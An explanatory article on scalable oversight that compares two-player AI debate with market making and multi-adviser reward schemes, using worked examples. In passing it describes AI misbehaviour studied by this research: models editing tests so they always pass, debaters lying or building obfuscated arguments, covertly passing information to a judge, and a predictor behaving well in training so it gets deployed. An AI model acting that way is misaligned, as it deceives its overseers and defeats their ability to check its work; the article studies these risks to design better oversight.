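# Market making and other adversarial alternatives to two-player AI debate

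## How two-player debate works and why people look for alternatives

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer, or even check, by themselves. Two copies of a capable model argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, and the judge's verdict supplies the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Other researchers have since designed different games with the same purpose. In market making, one model predicts the judge's final opinion while another tries to change it. Some schemes reward many advisers for what each one adds. In others, one model breaks a claim into pieces and another estimates how likely each piece is to be true. These designs are easiest to understand as responses to particular weaknesses in the original game.

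The name "debate" causes some confusion because it refers to two different methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge, which is meant for supervision, from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question in turn and take a majority vote with the aim of getting more accurate answers.

### Questions a judge cannot check

Training a model on a task requires some way to grade its work. If the task is a sum or a piece of code, a program can often do the grading. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that no program can grade, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished paper. It depends on dozens of small decisions, each with several defensible options, and the agent has to follow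 rules the assignment doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one.

Grading such work by how good it looks is a poor substitute. In *Writeup*, their account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. They also cite an agent in a 3D simulator that learned movements that only looked right in the 2D clip shown to the human grader. More recently, Li and colleagues note that models in slightly misconfigured coding environments have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the dishonesty spread to settings unrelated to code.

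Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. Still harder tasks have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point the flaws out, but its criticisms may also be wrong, so they need criticism too, and so on. Debate continues this process, with two models attacking each other's claims until they reach one that the judge can settle. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising models whose answers people cannot reliably judge on their own.

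### The 2018 protocol

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the answers and every statement) and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

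Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Unlike a lawyer, who has a client to defend, each debater chooses its own answer, which may be the same as its opponent's.

Step 5 makes the game zero-sum, and the method relies on this to give each debater a reason to expose the other. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty, which the designers don't have in advance. Two debaters with a shared reward could also settle on lies that agree with each other.

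Training uses self-play, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which one network plays both sides and improves against itself. Each debater therefore always faces an opponent of its own strength, which guards against one side telling lies that the other is too weak to refute. Because human verdicts are expensive, another model can learn to predict them and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can skip the debate by asking a question and stopping at step 2.

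Debate depends on a hypothesis that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone). They say that the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings and fail in others. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the original paper for mentioning the zero-sum game only briefly and neither formalising nor analysing it. This is a little harsh, since the original paper does prove a theorem about optimal play before an idealised judge, but the criticism is fair for human judges because nothing in the rules themselves connects winning with being right.

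The 2018 paper gives an example of how the connection could break. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's best rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A debate that follows one short line of argument gives Bob little room to convince the judge of that premise.

### Why a short debate can stand for a long argument

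Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

The full case for a destination is an argument tree, in which a claim splits into subclaims, and each of those splits again, down to pieces the judge can check directly. The tree may be far too large to read, but a debate follows only one path from top to bottom. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bob's answer was good enough to defeat her original one.

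One path is informative because an opponent chose it. Bob wants to win and needs to expose only one flaw, so he will steer towards the weakest part of Alice's case. If her case survives there, the judge has grounds to trust the parts that nobody examined. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible games. A single game between two strong players is still evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can count the final score.

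*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to current practice. One debater writes a large software change, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a library call, saying the library does not behave that way. The writer cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

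Debate works badly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them proves little. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when it is overstated. The paper adds that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### What an ideal debate could settle

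Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes according to the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues use these classes to estimate how much debate could expand the set of problems a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. They place no limit on the debaters' computing power.

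A judge working alone can settle only the problems that *H* solves directly. If one model can offer a proof *x*, the judge can accept a "yes" whenever some short *x* exists for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. This gives the class NP, the problems where a short proof of "yes" can be hard to find but is easy to check. A standard example is deciding whether a long logical formula can be made true. Finding values for its variables that make it true may take enormous effort, but checking proposed values is quick.

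Adding an opponent changes the condition. Alice offers *x*, Bob offers a reply *y*, and Alice deserves to win if there is some *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that can be expressed this way make up PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

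For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Each exchange halves the range, so if the enormous number has *n* binary digits, about *n* exchanges narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Checking the whole range would take up to 2ⁿ such tests.

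Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that learning belongs at the centre of any theory of scalable oversight. The theorem describes what perfect debaters could establish, but not whether training would ever produce them. In the prime-counting game, for example, Bob always knows which half is wrong, but a real debater might not.

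### Human debates and the errors nobody could find

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical one is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

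Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or took control of how the problem was framed. The team responded with a stricter format in which each round narrows to one disputed claim. The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguous phrases. For example, "the displacement of the iceberg" might or might not include the air bubble, and the debater would adopt whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

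The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards. A dishonest debater must then either fix its meaning in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving contradictory answers that the other side can quote to the judge. In the idealised theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that allows exponentially long proofs.

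Cross-examination did not help with arguments that neither debater fully understood. Elizabeth Barnes encountered one while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the mistake.

By December 2020 this had become the group's main finding. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such a case an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know the argument contains an error but neither can efficiently locate it. They also describe how to make one. A debater defending a false claim *F* picks some statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false: the second if *A* is true, and the first if it isn't. When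 nobody in the debate can tell whether *A* is true, nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater then splits each claim by the same method. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 small claims, of which one is false, and an honest opponent who has to guess the path will reach it about once in a thousand debates.

The honest debater can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who cannot name the bad step, and a sample step that looks fine. A judge who trusts every unrefuted argument will therefore accept obfuscated ones, but distrusting them would mean rejecting long honest arguments too.

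Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. But this was a small group working on its own problems, and it acknowledged in the discussion under the post that it had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the errors. Other experts might spot them, but they would still have to explain to a layperson why an argument is suspicious, and their reason may be only a feel for the subject gained by solving many similar problems. The logical recipe also does not depend on physics.

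Obfuscation undermines the inference that made short debates attractive, because Bob's failure to find a flaw is evidence for Alice only if he could have found one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have turned up its errors, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation emerged naturally in these experiments, which suggests that training could also lead to it. Later protocols avoid the problem for some classes of question, but with tradeoffs.

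### What an alternative has to improve on

Even when every error is easy to find, debate rewards a debater for convincing a particular judge. People judge partly by prior belief and intuition, and a model may learn to exploit that. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses this failure as "judge hacking". Some risk remains even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for what else they convey. In their formal model, a debater shades its reports slightly in each round without hurting its chance of winning, and the information it passes to the judge about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

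Debate is also hard to train. Training needs verdicts on whole transcripts, or a good enough model of those verdicts, and the debaters may use some of their capacity for arguing rather than answering. Irving and colleagues also worry that training could cycle. Both debaters would become honest and lose the ability to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then one of them would start lying again and win for a while.

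Evaluating an alternative to debate therefore requires knowing what it rewards, what happens to errors that no player can locate, and how many resources training and judging take.

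## Market making: predicting where the judge will end up

Market making replaces one of the two debaters with a predictor, which estimates what the judge will believe after reading all the arguments. The remaining debater, called the adversary, writes whatever will change that estimate the most. It has no fixed answer to defend, so it may argue for "yes" in one round and "no" in the next. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed the method in *AI safety via market making* (2020), and lists of scalable oversight protocols, such as the one in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), now include it alongside debate.

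*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes market making as a derivative of debate that uses a single debater. Both methods use adversarial arguments and a judge, but debate gives the user a model that can argue for its answers, while market making gives the user a predictor. The arguing model in market making is used only to train the predictor.

### The rules for a yes-or-no question

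In the simplest version, the predictor (M in the original) outputs the probability that the judge will answer yes, and the adversary (Adv) outputs text. Training on one question starts at *t* = 0, and Q₀ is the question.

1. The predictor reads the text so far, Qₜ, and gives a forecast pₜ of the judge's final belief.
2. The adversary reads the same text and writes an argument xₜ. It can query the predictor before it writes.
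3. The training program adds xₜ to the end of Qₜ, which makes Qₜ₊₁.
4. The count *t* goes up by one and the loop returns to step 1. It ends when the forecasts stop changing, or after a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads the question and every argument, then states a probability p* that the answer is yes. This is the final belief.

The judge appears only in step 5, so one judgment is the target for every forecast in the run. Even p₁, the forecast made after the first argument, estimates p*, the judge's belief at the end, rather than what the judge would think after reading that argument alone. An argument that looks strong on its own should therefore hardly change the forecast if a good rebuttal is likely to follow.

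In the first version of step 2, the adversary saw only the current forecast. Hubinger later edited the post so that the adversary could query the predictor on any question. The adversary can then cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions in its arguments, and Hubinger's claims about how hard a question the method can settle depend on this.

The predictor's loss at step *t*, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between the judge's belief and the forecast:

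−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to pₜ to zero gives pₜ = p*, so the best forecast is the judge's actual final belief. The minimum loss is zero only if the judge is certain.

The predictor often has no way to determine which arguments the judge will see. Because the loss is linear in p*, its best forecast is then the average of the judge's possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge is equally likely to end at 0.2 or at 0.8, the predictor should forecast 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 can therefore mean that the judge will stay undecided, or that the judge will take a side but the predictor cannot predict which.

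The adversary's loss at step *t* is much simpler:

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The adversary's reward is how far its argument moved the forecast, in either direction. No forecast follows the last argument, so trainers use the judge's belief p* instead. Alternatively, they can run the predictor once more, which is necessary if their training method passes gradients through the next forecast.

### Three rounds with numbers

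Suppose the question is whether the traveller from the earlier example should choose Bali over Alaska. The predictor opens at 0.30, and after three arguments the judge settles on 0.40.

| Round | Forecast | Argument the adversary then writes | Value that follows | Adversary's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Bali is warmer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.70 | The passport will not arrive in time | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.865 |
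| 2 | 0.45 | The trip falls in the rainy season | 0.40 (the judge) | 0.05 | 0.678 |

The loss in the middle row, for instance, is −0.4 log 0.70 − 0.6 log 0.30, or about 0.143 + 0.722. A perfect forecast of 0.40 would have given the minimum loss for this judge, 0.673. The losses for the three forecasts exceeded that minimum by about 0.023, 0.192 and 0.005, so most of the correction applies to the forecast of 0.70. That forecast moved too far in response to the weather, and on similar questions training will push the predictor to allow for a passport problem that nobody has mentioned yet.

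The adversary changed sides after the first round because it could earn a larger reward by doing so. With the forecast at 0.70, another argument for Bali could have earned at most 0.30, while an argument against it could have earned up to 0.70. The adversary often has more to gain by attacking whichever answer the forecast currently favours, which is the opponent's job in debate.

With enough training, the predictor's first forecast should be close to the belief the judge will eventually reach, and its later forecasts should stay close. The adversary would then earn almost no reward, whatever it wrote. Hubinger wants this result, and it is also why he discards the adversary and keeps only the predictor. The adversary's objective is unstable because the predictor keeps learning to anticipate whatever the adversary has found, and he doubts that the adversary would be of much use by the end.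 The user asks the predictor a question and gets its forecast without reading any arguments.

In the example, the adversary's rewards add up to 0.70 even though the first forecast was only 0.10 away from the judge's final belief. An adversary that planned ahead could collect extra reward by stretching out its information or swinging the forecast back and forth. The losses therefore assume per-step myopia, meaning that each model optimizes only for the current step's reward. The same problem arose with "How to buy a truth from a liar", an older proposal by Katja Grace to pay informants for changing the buyer's mind. Researchers dispute whether even myopic training would settle on the truth.

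The stopping rule also affects what the predictor learns. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks after that many rounds. On a hard question, the judge's view at that point may depend more on the judge's background than on the arguments. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran a simplified loop on existing models without training them, and stopped once the last three forecasts lay within 0.2 of each other or after ten forecasts. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), an earlier toy version, also left out training.

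A commenter on Hubinger's post raised this problem with the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries since and are still confused about parts of it. Hubinger replied that he intended convergence as the stopping rule. But he could not say what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than anything in its training, because that depends on how neural networks generalise, which is poorly understood.

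### The market behind the name

A prediction market sells shares in a future event. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If a yes share costs $p and a no share costs $(1 − p), the prices imply a probability of p for the event.

Hubinger imagines a trader in this market who can also influence the event. The trader's budget B is too small to affect the price. Each available action *a* would change the event's probability to pₐ. The trader wants to know which action, combined with the right bet, makes the most money.

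If the action raises the probability above the price, the trader should first buy yes shares. The budget buys B/p of them, and each pays $1 with probability pₐ, so the expected payout is B·pₐ/p. If the action lowers the probability, the trader should buy B/(1 − p) no shares, with an expected payout of B·(1 − pₐ)/(1 − p). Choosing the better bet gives:

B · max(pₐ/p, (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p))

At a price of 0.30, a trader with $100 can buy about 333 yes shares. If the trader can then raise the probability to 0.70, the expected payout is $233, compared with $100 if the probability stays at 0.30. Expected profit grows with the distance between the price and the new probability, whether the trader raises or lowers it.

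If somebody could take an action that would shift the probability of the event, they could profit by betting first and then acting. Other traders would expect this, so the price would move before anyone acted. Once the price stops moving, it is therefore roughly the probability of the event after every such action, even if nobody has taken any of them yet.

Market making replaces the event with the judge's opinion and the actions with arguments. A stable forecast then estimates what the judge would think after hearing everything that could change the judge's mind, which Hubinger calls "a sort of reflective equilibrium". The predictor plays the market maker, the party that quotes a price, and the adversary plays the trader.

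The trader's incentives only roughly match the adversary's. With a budget of B and a current probability of p, the trader's profit grows at a rate of B/p as the probability rises and B/(1 − p) as it falls, while the adversary earns the distance the probability moves. At a probability of 0.30, a trader with $100 makes about $33 by raising it to 0.40 but only $29 by lowering it to 0.10. The adversary would choose to lower it, because that is the larger shift. Hubinger notes the unequal rates, but they matter little to the argument because both payoffs reach zero only when nothing can move the probability.

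He also notes that a training run has a limited number of rounds, whereas the market argument assumes that the price already reflects every possible action. He answers that if the loop runs until the forecasts converge, no single further argument should move them much, since the adversary would have used it already. But two arguments that persuade only in combination could still move the forecasts, unless they fit into one message or the predictor can anticipate the second when it reads the first.

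Stability also depends on the adversary's ability. A weak adversary could leave the forecast stable because it fails to find the argument that would have changed the judge's mind. A 2023 survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*, takes a stable answer to be robust to every argument the adversary could present, which is correct but doesn't cover arguments the adversary is unable to find.

The largest difference from a real market is how the bet is settled. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a standard design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which traders report probabilities and receive or pay money once the outcome is known. A trader does strictly best by reporting its true belief. The predictor's logarithmic loss gives it the same incentive, but the loss is measured against the judge's final belief instead of the outcome. This encourages the predictor to report honestly what it expects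 the judge to think, which helps with the original question only if the judge ends up believing the truth.

### Answers in free text

A system that gives only the probability of "yes" has limited use, because it will get some answers wrong and a user who sees only a number has no explanation to check. Hubinger therefore extends the method to open-ended questions.

The loop stays the same, but the predictor now outputs a probability distribution over every string of text the judge might write as a final answer. A language model already provides one. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. At the end, the judge reads all the arguments and writes an answer, A. The predictor's loss at step *t* is:

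−log(M(Qₜ)|_A)

Here M(Qₜ)|_A is the probability that the predictor, having read Qₜ, gave to the answer the judge actually wrote. The adversary's loss becomes:

−KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The sum is zero when the two forecasts are identical and grows as the old forecast predicts the new one less accurately.

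For example, the traveller's question could allow any destination, not just two. The predictor gives Alaska a probability of 0.60, Bali 0.30 and Hawaii 0.10. The adversary then points out that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport, and the predictor changes its forecast to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The adversary's reward is 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.585. If the judge finally writes "Hawaii", the predictor's loss is 2.303 for the first forecast and 0.693 for the second.

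Changing the measure of distance also changes which arguments get the most reward. With absolute distance, moving a yes-or-no forecast from 0.01 to 0.11 gets the same reward, 0.10, as moving it from 0.45 to 0.55. With the KL measure, the first move gets about eight times the reward of the second. The free-text adversary therefore has more reason to look for arguments that raise the probability of an answer the predictor had almost ruled out, as a trader in the market would.

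In the free-text version, the distribution covers strings, so "Hawaii" and "I would go to Hawaii" count as different answers, and an adversary could earn something by changing how the judge is likely to phrase the answer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) goes beyond yes-or-no forecasts in a different way, with a mechanism that rewards information for its value to a decision.

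### Catching lies and overseeing the models

Nothing so far stops the adversary from lying. It gets the same reward for moving the forecast with a lie as with a true argument. To address this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate.

Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it. In later rounds, the adversary can question that copy and examine its internal computations for signs that it knew the claim was false. If the adversary finds a lie, it can write an argument that exposes it.

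Suppose a lie moves the forecast from 0.30 to 0.70. In the next round, the adversary exposes the lie and the forecast returns to about 0.30. The adversary earns about 0.40 for the exposure, as much as it earned for the lie. After enough runs, the predictor should learn that such lies get caught and do not affect the judge's final belief. It then stops reacting to them, and the adversary no longer earns a reward for lying, even in the round in which it tells the lie.

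Cross-examination can deter a lie only if it can expose the lie. Hubinger says it should discourage all lies that would be caught, and hopes this means all lies. As in debate, cross-examination offers little help with obfuscated arguments, because the copy cannot locate the error either.

Users will rely on the predictor, but cross-examination covers only the adversary, so the predictor needs a separate check. A predictor with goals beyond the current forecast might behave well during training so that it gets deployed, then act differently. Its forecasts can also influence the outcome, because the adversary consults the predictor before choosing its arguments. A predictor that looked ahead could therefore choose forecasts that make the judge easy to predict. Hubinger wants the predictor to forecast as though its output had no effect on the outcome.

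His solution is to have the judge inspect the predictor with the predictor's own help. He writes Amp(M)(Q) for the judge's answer to a question Q when the judge can consult M. The predictor's loss then gains an extra term, which is the answer to this question:

Amp(M)("What is the probability that M(Qₜ) is non-myopic?")

The adversary's loss includes a similar term about the adversary. Training therefore penalizes either model when the assisted judge suspects it of planning beyond the current step. For this to work, the predictor's training must include many questions relevant to oversight.

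Asking a model to help decide whether it can be trusted is circular, so the scheme depends on catching the problem early. If the predictor starts out harmless and the judge penalises the first signs of longer-term planning, the predictor never becomes a model that would give misleading help. If the judge misses those signs, the check becomes less reliable when it is most needed. Hubinger also acknowledges that market making requires keeping two different models safe, while debate requires only one, and that designers could add a similar overseer to debate.

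### What the judge's final belief is worth

Hubinger argues that market making is at least as "outer aligned" as debate, meaning that its training objective is at least as close to what people want, provided the models pursue it. He bases this on what the predictor has to take into account.

In a debate on an open question, the judge hears the strongest arguments for two positions. If Alice defends Alaska and Bob defends Bali, neither gains by pointing out that Hawaii is better than both, because that would mean giving up their own answer. The adversary in market making isn't committed to an answer, so it will bring up Hawaii as soon as that is the best way to move the forecast, and the predictor has to allow for this in advance. The predictor therefore tries to forecast what the judge will believe after hearing all the persuasive arguments the adversary can find, for any position. Hubinger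 thinks this is closer to what the judge would believe after full reflection.

The advantage is much smaller on yes-or-no questions, since there are only two positions. Hubinger expects the two methods to produce very similar results apart from this difference. In the discussion under the post, he said that market making's equilibrium is probably better than debate's because it is not limited to two sides, but that he does not believe this very strongly. He was mainly attracted to the method because it is compatible with per-step myopia.

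Hubinger concedes that market making inherits a central problem of debate, which is that the judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. In the discussion, he added that this could remain true even after the judge has seen every counterargument. The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Market making similarly depends on the judge believing the refutation after reading both it and the lie.

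When the judge ends up believing the wrong answer, training pushes the predictor towards that answer too. Suppose the correct answer is "no", but the judge finishes at 0.90 for "yes". A predictor that gives 0.90 has a loss of 0.325, while one that gives 0.10, which is much closer to the truth, has a loss of 2.083. The same problem arises when an argument contains an error that nobody can find. The judge has to guess whether to trust the argument, and the predictor learns to forecast that guess.

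*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* points out that debate and market making both sometimes deliberately reward misleading arguments to bring out the strongest arguments available. Market making has the advantage that the user receives only the predictor, not the trained persuader. But the predictor is trained on the judge's final belief, including any errors the persuader leaves in it.

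The adversary might also stop the judge from considering the other arguments. A reader of Hubinger's post gave the example of a first message that drastically changes the judge's opinion and persuades the judge not to read any further. The forecast would then be stable because the judge would never read the later arguments. The reader added that debate has the same problem.

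## More than two players: paying each adviser for what it adds

In market making, one model does all the arguing. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the original debate proposal, has suggested adding debaters instead, because a losing debater in a two-player contest has a reason to risk lying.

### Gambling when behind

Only one debater can win, and a debater who loses badly gets the same score as one who loses narrowly. Suppose Bob is defending the weaker answer. An honest case would convince the judge one time in ten, while a bold lie would work one time in four and fail embarrassingly otherwise. To maximize his chance of winning, Bob should lie. Irving suggests that games with more players could reduce this kind of gambling.

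The complexity results for debate cannot show whether he is right. They model the judge as a deterministic algorithm, which always returns the same verdict on the same transcript. Debaters with unlimited computing power can work out that verdict in advance, so a lie either always works or never works. Bob's lie, which works one time in four, cannot occur in the model. Two games can therefore look equally good in this analysis even if one works much better when the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Irving thinks comparing them would take a more precise model, possibly one in which the reward signal is sometimes corrupt.

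Adding players may not help by itself. If ten debaters compete for one prize, most expect to lose, and each has the same reason to gamble as Bob. There is also little theory about larger contests. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies contests between two agents and leaves three or more to future work.

One of the few results on larger debates is discouraging. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* models agents who all know the truth and answer a question in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds. The judge adds up the evidence, ignoring who selected it and why, and picks the answer with the most support. The true answer is slightly easier to support. The reward goes to one agent drawn at random from those who gave the winning answer. Every agent also slightly prefers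 the judge to be wrong.

With two agents and two possible answers, this works well. If Alice and Bob disagree, the true answer wins, so Bob tells the truth whatever Alice has said. Alice can foresee this, so she tells the truth too.

Suppose a third agent, Carol, answers last. Two agents can always outweigh one, so if Alice tells the truth and Bob lies, Carol decides the result. She has an even chance of the reward on either side, so her slight preference for misleading the judge makes her lie. Bob can foresee this. Lying gives him a one-in-two chance of the reward, while agreeing with Alice would give him one in three, because Carol would then join them. He would therefore lie, and he and Carol would outweigh Alice if she told the truth. Alice lies from the start, and all three give the false answer.

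The general theorem has the same pattern, in which all the agents tell the truth if their number is even and lie if it is odd. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the judge to be right. Real judges and models will not fit these assumptions closely, but the example shows that adding an honest-looking competitor can make a contest worse.

Another option is to stop making the debaters compete. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes a collaborative debate in which both debaters have the goal of adding as much information as possible about the correct answer with each message, given what the judge has already read. A debater then benefits from pointing out a weakness in its own case. The proposal responds to transcripts in which competing debaters misrepresented the requirements of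 a task or made overconfident claims. But the judge does not have the correct answer, so a training scheme needs a goal based on something the judge can measure.

### Why the judge should not pay straight away

One possible measure of what an adviser adds is the price a judge would pay for its information. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* proposes letting an AI system sell what it knows and using the profit as its reward. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A language model can get around this by inspecting the information for the buyer and then forgetting whatever it decides not to buy, as in a 2024 design called the Information Bazaar.

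Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that inspection is not enough, because a buyer who has read one fact may still lack another that changes its meaning. In their example, a judge gives an event a probability of 0.1. A persuasive claim raises this to 0.4, and further context lowers it to 0.2. The seller knows both the claim and the context.

Suppose the judge's forecast will receive a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happens. A judge who pays straight away values a message by how much it seems to improve that score. For the claim alone, the expected improvement is:

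0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311

With the context included, it is:

0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044

The seller earns about seven times as much by leaving out the context. The paper instead quotes log 4 and log 2, the improvements if the event happens, which rank the two options in the same order.

For markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting a buyer who is considering a claim go back to the market and buy context before deciding whether to buy the claim itself. Each later decision must draw on everything the buyer has bought. In their example, the buyer chooses between raw legumes, which are toxic, rice, which is unhealthy, and boiled legumes, which are the best option. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and another seller responds that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who uses this last fact only to evaluate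 the other offers, and then forgets it, will choose rice.

They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that has the same limits on using information without paying. But the protocol suits sellers who already have their information. A model in training has to generate it, often using considerable resources, so they propose a different scheme for that case.

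### The marginal value reward

The advisers are copies of one model, all with the same information, and the training scheme uses as many as necessary. They help the judge make a decision, which can be a forecast or any other choice.

1. The judge notes the decision it would make without advice, a₀.
2. The first adviser sends a message, x₁, and the judge notes the decision it would now make, a₁.
3. Another adviser reads everything so far and sends x₂. It can add to the case, or attack x₁. The judge notes a₂.
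4. The process continues until an adviser expects that anything it could say would earn less than silence.
5. The judge looks back over all N messages and estimates how much each one improved the decision.

The reward for message *n* is:

Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) − pₙ | x₁, …, x_N]

U(a) is the value of making decision *a*, and pₙ is the price of the message. E[… | x₁, …, x_N] is the judge's best estimate after reading everything. The judge relies on this estimate and never finds out what the decisions were really worth, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Because the judge waits until the end, a message that looked good at first can lose its reward once somebody has answered it.

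Suppose one adviser in the fact-checking example makes the claim and another supplies the context. The judge finishes at 0.2 and uses that probability to score both messages. At zero prices, the adviser whose claim misled the judge now loses about 0.047, and the one whose context corrected the mistake earns about 0.092.

The last column of the table below applies the same formula to the three arguments about Bali from the market-making example. Its figures, which are not from the paper, assume a log score and zero prices, and treat the predictor's forecasts as the judge's running beliefs. The two columns before it show what the adversary would earn under market making's yes-or-no and free-text rules.

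| Message | Belief before and after | Yes-or-no rule | Free-text rule | Marginal value reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali is warmer | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.339 | −0.169 |
| The passport will not arrive in time | 0.70 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.135 | +0.187 |
| The trip falls in the rainy season | 0.45 to 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 | +0.005 |
| Total | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.479 | +0.023 |

The first reward, for example, is 0.4 log(0.70/0.30) + 0.6 log(0.30/0.70). The judge's final belief is 0.40, which is closer to its opening belief of 0.30 than to 0.70. Measured against that final belief, the message that moved the judge from 0.30 to 0.70 made its belief less accurate, but market making gave that message its largest reward.

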